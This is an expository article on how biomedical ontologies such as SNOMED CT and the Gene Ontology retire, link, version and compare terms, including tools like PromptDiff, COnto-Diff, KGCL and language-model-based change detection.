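Both sides would refuse to rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C". Cimino's view is that the two concepts have different meanings. Smith's is that the older term belongs in N>, because it covers hepatitis C, hepatitis E and perhaps other diseases. An editor who followed Principle 19 would also refuse, because each term covers patients the other doesn't. Some patients with non-A-non-B hepatitis had hepatitis E, while a patient infected with both hepatitis B and hepatitis C has hepatitis C but falls outside the older term.

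The realist approach is more useful to researchers because it gives them a reason to keep examining the term. Some outbreaks of non-A-non-B hepatitis spread through contaminated water, while other cases followed transfusions. A realist would take that as a sign that the term covered more than one concept and needed to be split. Under Cimino's rule, nothing is wrong with the term, since it has a single clear meaning.

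The concept approach works better for the records from 1980. Unless the hospital kept blood samples it can retest, nobody can say which disease a given patient had. The record needs a term for what the doctor established: hepatitis with A and B ruled out. Such a term is close to "gallbladder calculus without mention of cholecystitis", the sort that Smith hoped to eliminate. Patient records need these terms and research needs terms for kinds of disease, so the case favours Cimino's later position that a terminology should include both.

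### Measuring drift

Editors of a large ontology can't argue over every concept in this way, so researchers have looked for measurements a program could make. *Concept drift and how to identify it* (Wang, Schlobach and Klein, 2011) divides a concept's meaning into its label, its intension (the properties that define it) and its extension (its members). Each can change from one version to the next.

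Wang and colleagues offer two ways to compare versions. The first starts from a known correspondence between old and new concepts and measures how far each concept's label, intension and extension have changed. The second makes no assumption about identity. It treats each concept as belonging to a single moment, links it to the most similar concept in the next version, and counts the remaining dissimilarity as drift. If an old concept's label best matches one new concept and its members best match another, they also call this a split, even though the old concept may not have covered two kinds of thing. They tried their methods on a political vocabulary, a legal ontology, several biomedical ontologies and the ontology of DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia.

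*On the Semantics of Concept Drift*, a reply from 2016, argues that only a change of intension counts as concept drift. The cases discussed so far can be sorted by what a program would detect:

| Change | Label | Stated definition | Known members | Does the meaning change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacemaker" becomes "implantable pacemaker" | Changes | Same | Same | No |
| Biologists find 2,000 more phosphoproteins | Same | Same | Change | No |
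| Editors add hepatitis C beside a "not elsewhere classified" term | Same | Same | Change | Yes, for the catch-all term |
| ICD-11 redefines stroke | Same | Changes | Change | Yes |
| "Non-A-non-B hepatitis" becomes "hepatitis C" | Changes | Changes | Change | Yes |

The program can't distinguish the phosphoprotein from the catch-all term, because only their members change. To tell them apart, somebody has to know that biologists made a discovery in one case and editors added a neighbouring term in the other. Counting only changes of intension gives the right answer for phosphoproteins, but it misses the drift in the catch-all if the program takes the intension from the stated definition. Measurements like these can help editors choose which concepts to review, but they can't replace the review.

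### Giving each term its own versions

Even careful editors have few ways to tell users which concepts they have changed. Fabry and colleagues observe that developers often just put a new version date on the whole ontology. Someone who has imported part of it, which may be thousands of classes, can't tell from the date whether any of those classes have changed. For a single term, often the only option is to make it obsolete, and editors have no clear guidelines on when to do so.

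One proposal is to package each term as an "ontological unit", which consists of an identifier and all the statements about the term. The unit's author labels each statement as analytic, meaning true by definition, or synthetic, meaning a claim about the world that could turn out to be false. In the proposal's example, "an apricot is a fruit of the tree *Prunus armeniaca*" is analytic and "an apricot contains vitamin A" is synthetic. If the author changes the statement about vitamin A, the unit gets a new version number but keeps its identifier. If the author changes an analytic statement that holds for every apricot, the result is a new unit with a new identifier.

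Cimino had made a similar distinction in 1998. His definition of pneumococcal pneumonia included its cause, the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, but not its treatment with penicillin. A new antibiotic would therefore not change the concept. OWL axioms do not record this distinction, so a program that has only the axioms cannot determine which of them an editor may safely revise.

The proposal is stricter than Principle 19. Fabry and colleagues want a new unit even when the author means the same thing by the new wording, because readers may understand it differently. This spares editors from judging which changes are minor, but it could produce a great many identifiers. For example, an apricot is by definition a fruit. If botanists revise the definition of "fruit", the new definition needs a new identifier, and the author of "apricot" must either keep pointing to the old "fruit" or issue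 a new "apricot". The same choice arises for every other kind of fruit in the ontology. Fabry and colleagues leave the detailed rules for versioning to future work.

Authors also have to label their statements before anyone knows which ones will prove false. Someone in 1980 might have written that a single virus causes all non-A-non-B hepatitis. If they had labelled the statement synthetic, they could have corrected it after the discovery of hepatitis E and kept the term. Labelling it analytic would have made the single virus part of the definition, and the term would have turned out to denote nothing.

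## How is a term retired without stranding the data that use it?

Under the rule of concept permanence, editors can neither change a faulty term's meaning nor delete the term, so they retire it. People should then stop using the term in new records, but anyone who finds its identifier in an old record should still be able to look up what it meant and which current term, if any, could replace it.

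### Retiring a term in the OBO ontologies

The Gene Ontology describes what genes and their products do, and biologists annotate gene products with its terms. According to the Gene Ontology's *Obsoleting an Existing Ontology Term*, before retiring a term, an editor checks which annotations use it or its children and whether other parts of the ontology depend on it. The editor then emails the affected groups the reason for the proposal, the number of annotations based on experiments and a deadline for objections. If nobody objects by then, the editors assume everyone agrees.

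OBO Foundry's *Notification of Changes* recommends announcing a change at least seven days before the release that contains it. A note published with the release doesn't count, because by then users can no longer object or prepare. Seven days gives a laboratory time to object, though probably not to re-examine several hundred annotations.

The OBO Foundry's rules for the edit itself come to six steps:

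1. Set the annotation `owl:deprecated` to true and put the word "obsolete" in front of the label.
2. Keep the identifier and the textual definition.
3. Remove the term's own logical axioms.
4. Remove or replace every use of the term elsewhere in the ontology.
5. Name an exact replacement, or other terms that might fit, if there are any.
6. Give the reason for the retirement (this step is optional).

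Removing the axioms stops a reasoner from drawing conclusions from a term that the editors no longer trust. The textual definition can stay because a reasoner infers nothing from it.

Step 4 requires more than a search for the identifier. Suppose an anatomy ontology states that the nail is part of the fingertip, and that the fingertip is part of the finger. A reasoner can infer that the nail is part of the finger. If the editors retire "fingertip" without a replacement, they have to remove both statements, and the reasoner can no longer make that inference. To preserve the conclusion, they must state directly that the nail is part of the finger. If they replace "fingertip" with another term, they can use the new term in both statements.

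An automatic check reports an error if a retired term still has axioms, or if another term's axioms still mention it. The check covers only the ontology, but databases elsewhere may keep using the identifier for years, and their owners depend on step 5.

### "Replaced by" and "consider"

An OBO editor can point to a retired term's successors in two ways. The annotation "replaced by" names one exact replacement, so a program can swap the identifiers automatically. If the editor uses "consider" instead, the annotation names terms that might fit, and a person has to look at each record and choose. INCATools' *Looking up obsoleted entities*, part of the manual for a toolkit that queries ontologies, makes the same distinction.

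The OBO Foundry's example of an exact replacement comes from the Ontology for Biomedical Investigations. Its editors retired a term for a laboratory test, "cell lysate MHC competitive binding assay using radioactivity detection", because they had merged it with another. The retired entry keeps its label and definition and lists the reason for its retirement and a single replacement, so a program can update every record that uses the old term.

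Retiring the Gene Ontology term "ribosomal chaperone activity" needed more judgement. Editors had classified it as a molecular function, but it referred to a class of gene products and a biological process. The retired entry lists three possible replacements. One biologist may have used the old term for what a protein does and another for the process it takes part in, so somebody has to check the evidence behind each annotation, because a program that picked the first term on the list would enter claims that no biologist had made.

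Some OBO ontologies, including the Gene Ontology and the Human Phenotype Ontology, also merge terms by deleting the old entry and listing its identifier as an alternative identifier of the surviving term. Programs can still update records automatically, but the current file loses the old label and definition unless an editor copied them across. A reader who suspects that the two terms never meant quite the same thing then has to check earlier releases, which is another reason to keep those available.

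### Typed links in SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT's editors similarly retire a concept by making it inactive, along with every relationship it takes part in, and recording a reason. SNOMED International's *Inactivate Concept in an Extension* tells them to leave the concept's names active so that people can still read old records. Members also get the *International Edition Concept Inactivation Reports*, a monthly list of retired concepts, and can raise concerns about them.

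A retired concept no longer has parents or children, as Health and Social Care Information Centre's *SNOMED CT Inactives Fact sheet v1.0* (2019) explains to suppliers of English health software. A search for everything under "asthma" will therefore miss patients whose doctors used an asthma code that editors have since retired. To recover them, a program needs a link from the retired concept to a current one. SNOMED CT has several types of link, which SNOMED International's *Historical Association Reference Sets* defines. SNOMED International's *Draft Editorial Guidance* adds what users should do when they meet any of the first five types below:

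| Link | The retired concept | What to do with an old record |
|---|---|---|
| SAME AS | Duplicated another concept | Switch to the other concept without review |
| REPLACED BY | Has one near substitute, often a more general one | Switch, but let the user pick something better |
| POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO | Was ambiguous | Choose the meaning the doctor intended |
| PARTIALLY EQUIVALENT TO | Joined several conditions with "and" or "with" | Record all of the successors |
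| POSSIBLY REPLACED BY | Is outdated, and has several near substitutes | Choose the closest, or something better |
| WAS A | Was a catch-all such as "not otherwise specified" | No instruction, but the link leads to its former parent |

#### One or the other

SNOMED CT once had a concept called "contusion, scrotum or testis". It now has separate concepts for a bruised scrotum and a bruised testis, and the retired concept is linked to each as POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO. SNOMED International's *POSSIBLY_EQUIVALENT_TO* requires every old record of a concept retired this way to fit one of the listed concepts. Moving the record there must not add to what the doctor recorded or lose any of it.

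An editor can break this rule by listing a concept that is too general. Suppose the list contained "contusion of scrotum" and "contusion, genital organs". Records of patients with a bruised testis would have to be moved to the second, and a search for injuries of the testis would no longer find them.

A replacement concept that is too specific causes the opposite error. In SNOMED CT, editors had linked a retired "anthrax" concept to both the current "anthrax" and "inhalational anthrax". The doctors who used the old code had recorded nothing about the lungs, so moving their patients' records to "inhalational anthrax" would add a finding. That finding would usually be false, because anthrax more often infects the skin.

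Even a correct list of replacements doesn't contain enough information to sort the records. "Contusion, scrotum or testis" doesn't specify which part was bruised, so anyone who moves a record to "contusion of testis" is adding a detail and needs evidence for it, such as the doctor's notes. SNOMED International therefore leaves the choice to the user and asks software vendors to display all the options. If there is no such evidence, the only accurate course is to leave the record under the retired code.

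#### All together

PARTIALLY EQUIVALENT TO also links a retired concept to several replacements, but the record needs all of them. If editors retired "asthma with eczema", a patient's record that used it would have to list asthma and eczema separately. A program that picked only one would drop the other diagnosis from the record.

SNOMED International's *Changes to Components*, a chapter of the current editorial guide, is less clear about concepts that use "and/or". It includes them under PARTIALLY EQUIVALENT TO and also requires every successor to appear in the patient's notes. A patient recorded as having "asthma and/or eczema" may have only one of them, so following both instructions could add a disease the patient doesn't have to the record. POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO would not fully fit either, because it lists successors as alternatives and some of these patients have both diseases.

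#### Outdated concepts

Editors use POSSIBLY REPLACED BY when research shows that what people thought was a single disease, substance or organism is actually several. The old concept wasn't badly worded, but none of the new ones matches any meaning it had. "Non-A-non-B hepatitis" would be a good candidate, and its replacements would include hepatitis C and hepatitis E. Someone would have to decide which new concept applies to each patient, and many of the records from 1980 don't contain enough information to do that.

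Some outdated concepts have no successor. SNOMED International's *Outdated Concept* gives the example of the "ice pick" lobotomy, last performed in 1967. No current procedure is a suitable substitute, so the records of patients who had the operation should keep the retired code. Editors also provide no link to a successor when they can't establish what a concept meant.

WAS A linked retired catch-all terms to their parents. Editors stopped using it for newly retired concepts in July 2018 and now use REPLACED BY, still with the parent as the successor, creating the parent if it doesn't exist. A record of "viral hepatitis, not elsewhere classified" would become "viral hepatitis". This loses the fact that the doctor had ruled out the other listed types, but the list may have changed since then anyway.

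### Searching old records without changing them

A hospital doesn't have to rewrite its records to use these links. SNOMED CT's query language can add retired concepts to a search. SNOMED International's *History Supplements* gives this query for asthma:

`<< 195967001 |Asthma| {{ + HISTORY-MIN }}`

The symbol `<<` selects asthma and everything below it in the hierarchy. HISTORY-MIN adds the retired concepts that have a SAME AS link to any of these. HISTORY-MOD follows more kinds of link, so it finds more patients but also includes more who don't belong. A still broader search is suitable when a person will review the resulting list.

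For a study of testis injuries, a search that followed only SAME AS would miss everybody recorded under "contusion, scrotum or testis". Also following POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO would find them all, including those who had bruised only the scrotum. Researchers can choose which error to accept in each study, and a mistake in one study doesn't enter the patient's record.

Analysts can also convert old codes to current ones, which SNOMED International calls data healing. Its *Historical Analytics* recommends doing this only for a particular analysis and leaving the original record unchanged. There are also legal reasons to keep the original, since it shows what the doctor recorded at the time.

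### When editors retire the successor too

DICOM, the standard for exchanging medical images, once replaced its code for "spine" with another SNOMED code. SNOMED CT's editors later retired the replacement as ambiguous. DICOM's *Content Mapping Resource* (2024) now maps both codes to a third, which means "structure of vertebral column".

SNOMED International has written rules for combining links in such a chain. Let A be "contusion, scrotum or testis", B "contusion of testis" and C "contusion of scrotum", and write A → {B, C} for "A is POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO B or C". Suppose the editors later find that B is ambiguous too, and divide it into D and E. The rule is

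A → {B, C} and B → {D, E} imply A → {C, D, E}.

A record under A had two possible successors after the first retirement and has three after the second. If B had instead been a duplicate of D, the result would be A → {C, D}, and the record would still have two. When editors replace one of m successors with k new ones, the list has at most m − 1 + k. After n retirements that each split one concept in two, counting A's own, the record has n + 1 possible successors. Someone may be able to rule out most of them by reading the notes, but not from the links alone.

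The rules don't always keep track of a poor fit. According to SNOMED International's *REPLACED_BY*, that link means that the two concepts are not equivalent. Suppose editors retired "contusion of scrotum or testis during sport" and replaced it with the more general "contusion, scrotum or testis". When they later retire the general concept, the rule gives

A REPLACED BY B and B → {C, D} imply A → {C, D}.

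Here A is the sports injury, and C and D are the two separate contusions. The sports injury is now POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO each of them, which should mean that moving a record loses nothing, but the detail about sport is lost. POSSIBLY REPLACED BY would describe the result better, because it doesn't imply equivalence.

Another rule can make a list of successors look more certain than it is. When a national organisation takes over a concept from the international edition, SNOMED International can't know what happens to it afterwards, so the rule removes it from the list. If "contusion of testis" moved in this way, "contusion, scrotum or testis" would have only one successor left, "contusion of scrotum". A program might treat this as a safe replacement and record every patient with a bruised testis as having a bruised scrotum.

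Combining links can also exaggerate the uncertainty. SNOMED International's *Working with Historical Associations* gives a hypothetical example by David Markwell. In 2003 editors retire A as a duplicate of B, and in 2004 they retire B as a duplicate of C. In 2010 they discover that C is ambiguous between D and E. Following the links makes A ambiguous too, but the ambiguity may have come from the wording of C's name, while A had always clearly meant D. In that case the correct link is A SAME AS D, and the editors were wrong in 2003 to call A a duplicate of B. To find the error, someone has to review A seven years after it was retired.

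Markwell wanted the old links to remain so that users could follow the whole chain. Others at SNOMED International preferred to point every retired concept directly to a current one, which is simpler for users. In October 2018 an advisory group confirmed that editors may change a link's target. An analyst investigating why a search result has changed can find the earlier target only in the full release, which includes the history of every entry.

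The status of the combination rules is uncertain. They appear on SNOMED International's editorial discussion pages but not in the current editorial guide's chapter on retiring concepts. A rule involving WAS A carries the note "tricky one - suggest detailed review!", and a commenter objected that another rule made no sense. SNOMED International intends its editing software to apply the rules, so most users will see only the resulting links. Anyone writing their own conversion program should treat the rules as working guidance.

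### How reliable are the links?

Retired concepts make up a substantial part of SNOMED CT. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* counts them by reason in the December 2025 release, for a total of about 143,800. Duplicates account for 38,888, or 27%, and under the current rules a program can convert these without review. Another 32,800, or 23%, are ambiguous and generally need a person's decision. These percentages are shares of retired concepts, not of patient records, and some may never have appeared in a record.

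The same counts only roughly indicate how many retired concepts have no successor. Editors could not determine the meaning of 415, and the current guide allows no link for these. Another 22,433 have moved elsewhere, and a MOVED TO link identifies the new owner's section of SNOMED CT but not the new concept. The guide also lets editors omit a successor for some of the 9,041 outdated concepts and the 15,807 that broke editorial policy. The number without a successor could therefore be far higher than 415.

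Where there is a link, it may be of the wrong type. SNOMED International found 213 REPLACED BY links between concepts with identical full names, such as two concepts both named "acute cecitis". If these pairs are true duplicates, they should have SAME AS links, and users have been asked to review them unnecessarily. Other REPLACED BY links connect concepts that differ widely in meaning. One replaces "primary repair of torn capsule of knee, cruciate" with "procedure on knee joint". Another replaces "no diagnosis on Axis II" with "psychological finding". Axis II was the part of an American psychiatric manual that covered personality disorders and intellectual disability, so a search for psychological findings could now return patients because a doctor recorded "no diagnosis on Axis II".

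Software can hide the difference between the two types. *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* describes a program that finds retired codes and suggests current ones. The program looks up both SAME AS and REPLACED BY links and presents the results as equivalent in meaning. This is correct for a duplicate, but for the knee operation it would lose the information that a surgeon made a repair.

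Editors have also retired concepts for the wrong reason. They retired one "Homo sapiens" concept as ambiguous, apparently because it had "man" and "woman" as synonyms, although its full name was clear. They linked it to "Homo sapiens", "man" and "woman", which implied that a doctor who chose it might have meant any of the three. They should have retired it as a duplicate of the current "Homo sapiens", with a single SAME AS link. Under the current guide, editors retire bad synonyms separately and link each to the right concept.

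*Analyzing SNOMED CT's Historical Data* (2016) looked for such problems systematically. The study combined the statements about each concept, name and relationship into a history profile, then applied formal concept analysis, which can find rules such as "every concept with this reason for retirement also has that type of link". The aim was to make these rules explicit, because SNOMED CT's release format had only partly formalised which reasons go with which links.

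In *Representing SNOMED CT Concept Evolutions using Process Profiles*, Ceusters and Bona use such profiles to trace four concepts called "General symptom NOS" ("not otherwise specified"). Their data came from the January 2016 release, which records changes across 29 versions. From the second version onwards, three of the concepts had SAME AS links to the fourth. In January 2010 editors retired the fourth as well, and the profiles show SAME AS links from it back to the other three. A program that followed only SAME AS links would go in a circle and never reach an active concept. It could get out only by following a WAS A link to "General symptom".

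None of this gives an overall error rate. After a discussion in April 2019, a reviewer tried to estimate one by drawing four random samples of 100 retired concepts, each with one of its links. SNOMED International's *HIstorical Associations* reports that the review was only half complete. The reviewer left out pairs with identical names, expecting more errors among the rest, and a hurried look at the first two samples supported that expectation. In one of those samples, the reviewer took REPLACED BY to mean exact identity, contrary to SNOMED International's definition, so part of the disagreement is about what the links mean.

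Retiring a term also affects people who never edit SNOMED CT. In *Quality issues on mappings between ICD10 and SNOMED CT*, Reynares and Splendiani compared two widely used sets of mappings from ICD-10 codes to single SNOMED CT concepts. The sets disagreed on 481 of 1,747 codes, and they attributed 4% of the disagreements to obsolete terms. That is about 19 codes, or 1% of those compared, even though the two SNOMED CT releases were only four months apart. Once someone has converted a dataset with an outdated mapping, the error is very hard to detect from the converted data alone.

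## How are the differences between two versions found and recorded?

SNOMED CT's editors record what they do to each concept, so users can follow a retired code to its successor. Users of other ontologies may have only an old file and a new one. Noy and Klein, who proposed the four compatibility tests, call a change traced if a log of the edits exists, and untraced if only the two versions survive. People have to compare the versions to find untraced changes.

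Programmers usually compare two versions of a program line by line. This works badly for ontologies because, as *PROMPTDIFF* (Noy and Musen, 2002) points out, two identical ontologies can have different text. The order of the statements in an ontology file has no meaning. If someone opens the Amsterdam ontology in a new editing tool and saves it without making changes, the tool may reorder the statements, and a line-by-line comparison will then show hundreds of differences.

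Structural comparison avoids this by treating each version as a set of statements and listing those that appear in only one version. The tools ROBOT and Bubastis work this way. Their output is still hard to read. If an editor moves Drawbridge from one parent class to another, the tools list a deleted statement and an added one, and the reader has to notice that the two record a single move. *A change language for ontologies and knowledge graphs* (Hegde, Vendetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build and use biomedical ontologies. Of those who responded, 82% said it was very important to understand changes in the ontologies they used, but only 8% were satisfied with the current ways of viewing them.

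### Matching old terms to new ones

Suppose Drawbridge is missing from the new version and Movable Bridge has appeared. The editor may have renamed a class, or deleted one and created another. Noy and Musen's algorithm, PromptDiff, tries to settle such cases with ten matchers, each a simple rule for guessing which terms correspond. In this example it could work as follows:

1. One matcher pairs classes that have the same name, such as Bridge with Bridge and Fixed Bridge with Fixed Bridge.
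2. Another looks below the paired Bridge classes. Only one subclass on each side is still unpaired, so it pairs Drawbridge with Movable Bridge.
3. The matchers run again, and can now compare the subclasses of Drawbridge with those of Movable Bridge.
4. The algorithm stops when a full round produces nothing new.

Noy and Musen report that PromptDiff found 96% of the correct matches between versions of ontologies from large projects. That figure is recall, so it doesn't measure how many of the proposed matches were wrong. The guess in step 2 could easily be wrong, since Movable Bridge is a broader class than Drawbridge if it also covers swing bridges.

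In *COnto–Diff*, Hartung, Groß and Rahm (2013) compared PromptDiff with their own program on two versions of a mouse anatomy ontology. The editors had merged four redundant concepts into others, and PromptDiff recognised none of the merges. For example, the old version had two concepts named "smooth muscle tissue", and the editors kept one. PromptDiff matched the other to "posteromedial cortical amygdaloid nucleus", a part of the brain. Hartung and colleagues suspect that PromptDiff matches each concept only once, so it looked for a match among the concepts that were left. This was a test on one ontology by the developers of a competing program, but the errors are clear from the concept names. PromptDiff now runs only on old versions of the ontology editor Protégé, though the Protégé Wiki lists a successor, OWLDiff, that uses several of PromptDiff's algorithms.

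### Grouping small edits into large ones

COnto-Diff found all four merges because it uses identifiers and synonyms as well as names. The surviving concept "adipose tissue" had the old identifier of "fat" among its synonyms, so the program matched both old concepts to it. It then applies rules that replace small edits with larger ones. Two of its rules together amount to this:

map(a, c) and map(b, c) → merge({a, b}, c),

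where a and b are different old concepts, c is a new one, and neither a nor b maps to anything else. In an example from brain anatomy, the rule turns two separate correspondences into a single merge of "accessory cochlear nucleus" and "anterior cochlear nucleus" into "cochlear ventral nucleus". Other rules collect new concepts into a new branch, or combine a deleted and an added parent link into a move. Together they reduce the 26 small edits in the example to 10.

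Hartung and colleagues also compared yearly versions of four large biomedical ontologies. For the Gene Ontology in 2009, COnto-Diff reduced 13,570 small edits to 4,304. Across all eight comparisons, the reduced list was 30% to 43% as long as the list of small edits.

COnto-Diff also reports a "leaf split" when editors add subclasses to a class that had none. For example, "decidua", the lining of the womb in pregnancy, gained the subclasses "decidua basalis" and "decidua capsularis". The old concept was not ambiguous, and anything filed under it is still correct. Every split in the eight comparisons was of this kind. If editors instead retire an ambiguous concept and create two new ones, the program can report a split only if it can match the old concept to both. Otherwise the output shows an obsolete concept and two additions, with no connection between them.

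Every edit has an inverse, and the inverse of a merge is a split. Hartung and colleagues converted each old version to the new one and back, and recovered the original concepts and relationships exactly in all eight cases. But reversing a merge doesn't separate the data attached to the merged concepts. If a curator has moved all the annotations for "fat" to "adipose tissue", undoing the merge restores the concept "fat" but doesn't identify which annotations belong to it.

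Hartung and colleagues also checked how changes to the Gene Ontology between May 2008 and January 2011 affected a set of human gene annotations. Merges affected 125 annotations, which a program could update automatically. Another 197 used terms that had become obsolete, and 707 used terms that had gained subclasses. They recommend consulting an expert in both of the latter cases, although an annotation to a term with new subclasses may still be correct but less specific than it could be.

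### Logical difference

Two versions can differ by one line and still support very different conclusions. To measure this, choose a vocabulary Σ (the terms that matter to a particular user) and compare what the versions entail about it. The logical difference from O₁ to O₂ is

Diff(O₁, O₂) = {φ : φ uses only terms in Σ, O₂ ⊨ φ and O₁ ⊭ φ}.

Diff(O₁, O₂) is the set of conclusions in the vocabulary Σ that follow from the new version, O₂, but not from the old version, O₁. Swapping O₁ and O₂ gives the conclusions that the new version loses. If an editor only adds axioms and Σ is the old vocabulary, an empty Diff(O₁, O₂) means that the new version is a conservative extension of the old.

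Consider three axioms:

1. Every drawbridge is a bridge.
2. Every bridge is a traffic connection.
3. Every traffic connection is a public structure.

An editor notices that some bridges carry only pipes and deletes axiom 2. A structural comparison lists one deletion, but a program can no longer infer any of four subclass statements: that bridges are traffic connections, that they are public structures, and the same two statements about drawbridges. The editor meant to withdraw only the claim that all bridges carry traffic, and may not have thought about ownership.

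If d classes lie at or below Bridge and u classes lie at or above Traffic Connection, deleting the link between them can remove up to d × u subclass statements. In the example, this is 2 × 2 = 4. With Bridge itself, forty kinds of bridge, and five classes at or above Traffic Connection, it would be 41 × 5 = 205. The actual number may be lower because other axioms may still support some of these statements.

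A smaller vocabulary makes the result easier to use. For a team that maintains drawbridges and needs to know only whether they are public, Σ contains Drawbridge and Public Structure, and the list of lost subclass statements has one entry. If the statements may also describe compound concepts, the list can be infinite. For example, the edit removes the conclusion that anything next to a bridge is next to a traffic connection, as well as the corresponding conclusion about anything next to those things, and so on without end. A practical tool therefore has to restrict the form of the statements or show only some of them.

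Ochs, Perl and colleagues (2015), in *Summarizing and visualizing structural changes during the evolution of biomedical ontologies*, warn that side effects of small edits to biomedical ontologies often go unnoticed because the ontologies are so large. To address this, they summarise the structural changes in a diagram they call a Diff Abstraction Network.

Logical comparison also misses some changes that matter. Suppose an editor renames "non-A-non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C" without changing the axioms. The logical difference is empty because a reasoner ignores labels, but people will now misread old records. A structural comparison does list the changed label. However, it also lists changes that have no logical effect, such as adding the redundant axiom "every drawbridge is a traffic connection" when axioms 1 and 2 are still present. A careful reviewer would therefore use both comparisons.

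### Recording a change as it happens

If editors record each edit when they make it, nobody has to guess later whether Drawbridge was renamed or deleted. They need a consistent way to write the record, and change languages provide one. Hegde and colleagues developed the Knowledge Graph Change Language (KGCL) for ontologies and for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. Its commands are a restricted form of English that a program can also read. One of their examples is:

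`rename ENVO:01000575 from 'wax' to 'oil'`

The KGCL record of the change from "wax" to "oil" contains the kind of edit, identifiers for the edit and the term, and the term's old and new names. A program can therefore check that the term is still called "wax" before applying the edit, and can later reverse it. A line-by-line comparison would show only that "oil" had replaced "wax" on one line. A KGCL command that retires a term can also name its replacement. *Package org.incenp.obofoundry.kgcl.model* documents the Java version of the language, which has elements for recording a change's provenance (where it came from) and can bundle a set of changes with the activity that produced them.

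The example also shows that users of a change language must judge for themselves whether a change is correct. The rename command is valid, but wax and oil are different materials, so an editor who follows the rule of concept permanence should create a new term instead of renaming the old one. Recording the command clearly makes the mistake easier to spot, but someone still has to review the change.

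People can use the same commands to request changes. Many ontology teams keep their files and requests on GitHub, a site for managing software projects, where an editor normally reads each request and makes the change by hand. Only 17% of the people Hegde and colleagues surveyed were very satisfied with how long this took. Their program Ontobot reads KGCL commands in a request and prepares the edit, which a curator must approve before it enters the ontology. Users of BioPortal, a website that hosts biomedical ontologies, don't have to learn the commands, although according to *BioPortal*, the site's change-request service uses KGCL internally.

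In early 2025, KGCL did not yet cover merges or splits, and some users were asking for full support for logical definitions. These are among the edits that cause the most trouble for old records. KGCL describes only the change to the ontology or graph, while its database counterpart, the schema modification operator, also specifies what happens to the stored data.

Change logs can also be wrong. In *OM4OV*, Qiang, Taylor and Wang (2024) tested a program that detects changes using the official change logs of Brick Schema, an ontology for buildings. Editors had written these logs by hand, and some entries conflicted with the actual differences between versions. Comparing the two versions is therefore worthwhile even when a log exists.

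### Language models as ontology editors

Qiang and colleagues built Agent-OV, a program based on a language model that sorts terms into unchanged, updated, added and deleted. To test it, they made two copies of each of 11 ontologies, removed some terms from one copy or the other, and replaced up to a quarter of the terms with equivalents from a related ontology. Agent-OV's scores were close to 100% for unchanged terms, generally good for added and deleted terms, and relatively low for updated terms.

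A single overall score would hide this weakness. If editors rename 50 of 1,000 terms and leave the rest unchanged, a program that matches all the unchanged terms but none of the renamed ones finds 95% of the matches and misses every change. Agent-OV can also miss changes in a term's surroundings, because it treats a term as unchanged if its name and description are the same. It would usually overlook a class that an editor had moved.

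Many of the errors depend on the threshold for how similar two terms must be to count as a match. In an ontology about conferences, the program matched "Start_of_conference" to "startDate" when the threshold was 0.80. At 0.90 it found no match and reported the old term as deleted. Lowering the threshold finds more updates but produces more false ones. The correct answer can also be debatable. The test's answer key had "ConferenceEvent" becoming "Event", so the program's choice of "AcademicEvent" counted as an error, though Qiang and colleagues consider it a reasonable reading.

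Using a third ontology improved the detection of updates in the artificial tests. If experts have already mapped an old term and a new term to the same term in that ontology, the program can match the two without guessing. The method could not be tried on Brick Schema because Brick's mappings to other ontologies were too incomplete.

Qiang and colleagues ran these tests on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. *LLM Driven Justified Ontology Alignment* tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini Pro, on matching terms between different conference ontologies, and asked them to justify each match. The models proposed good candidates, particularly for terms with similar wording. A renamed term often has quite different wording, so this result is less reassuring for updated terms than for unchanged ones.

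Models can also write the edits, as in a prototype by Hegde and colleagues that turns requests in ordinary English into KGCL commands. The prototype ran only inside ChatGPT, which made it hard to evaluate, so Hegde and colleagues began collecting past requests from GitHub and the edits people made in response. Researchers can use such a collection to measure how often a model proposes the edit that human curators accepted.

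Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoOntology*, let a model revise an ontology without a curator. The ontology helps a data agent find its way around databases and files. A second agent studies the data agent's past successes and failures, traces a recurring problem to part of the ontology and proposes an edit. The system then runs the data agent on the same validation questions with the old version L and the edited version L′. It keeps the edit only if

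score(L′) − score(L) ≥ τ,

where τ is a minimum improvement chosen in advance. The system also logs each rejected edit, the problem it was meant to solve and its test result, so that the agent doesn't keep proposing it. That is more than a KGCL command records about why somebody wanted a change.

On a benchmark of open-ended research into company filings, the data agent's accuracy over whole investigations was an average of 17.8 percentage points higher with an ontology than without one across six models. The gain ranged from 4.8 points for Qwen3.5-Flash to 26.7 for GPT-5.5. On BIRD, a test of writing database queries, the average gain was 7.4 points. These gains combine the benefit of the ontology's first version with that of the later edits, and they don't measure how often the edits were wrong.

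Unlike a curator's check, Chong and colleagues' test also passes an edit that changes a term's meaning if it helps the data agent answer more questions, even if it would mislead someone reading older records. Each model develops its own version from the same starting point, and an edit that helps one may not help another. After several rounds, two agents could use the same term differently, and anyone combining their work would need a mapping between the two ontologies.

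## How much meaning is lost when one vocabulary is mapped to another?

A mapping pairs terms from two vocabularies, or from two versions of one vocabulary. People often share mappings as two-column tables, with one column for each vocabulary's codes. Such a table doesn't show whether the paired terms mean the same thing, so a program that swaps one code for the other may change the meaning of a record.

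### Kinds of match

SKOS, a web standard for describing vocabularies, has names for the common kinds of match. If A is the set of things that the first term covers and B is the set that the second covers, the main ones come to this:

| Match | How the sets compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | A = B | "Obstruction of bile duct" in two medical classifications |
| Broad | B contains A and more | "Red Delicious" to "apple" |
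| Narrow | A contains B and more | "Apple" to "Red Delicious" |
| Related | Not specified | "Limb" to "extremities" |

SKOS itself is less strict than the table. It defines a match as exact if the two terms are interchangeable in a wide range of searches, and as "close" if they are interchangeable only in some. SNOMED CT's typed links make similar distinctions within a single vocabulary and carry the same risks. Mapping to a broader term loses detail, and mapping to a narrower one adds detail that nobody recorded.

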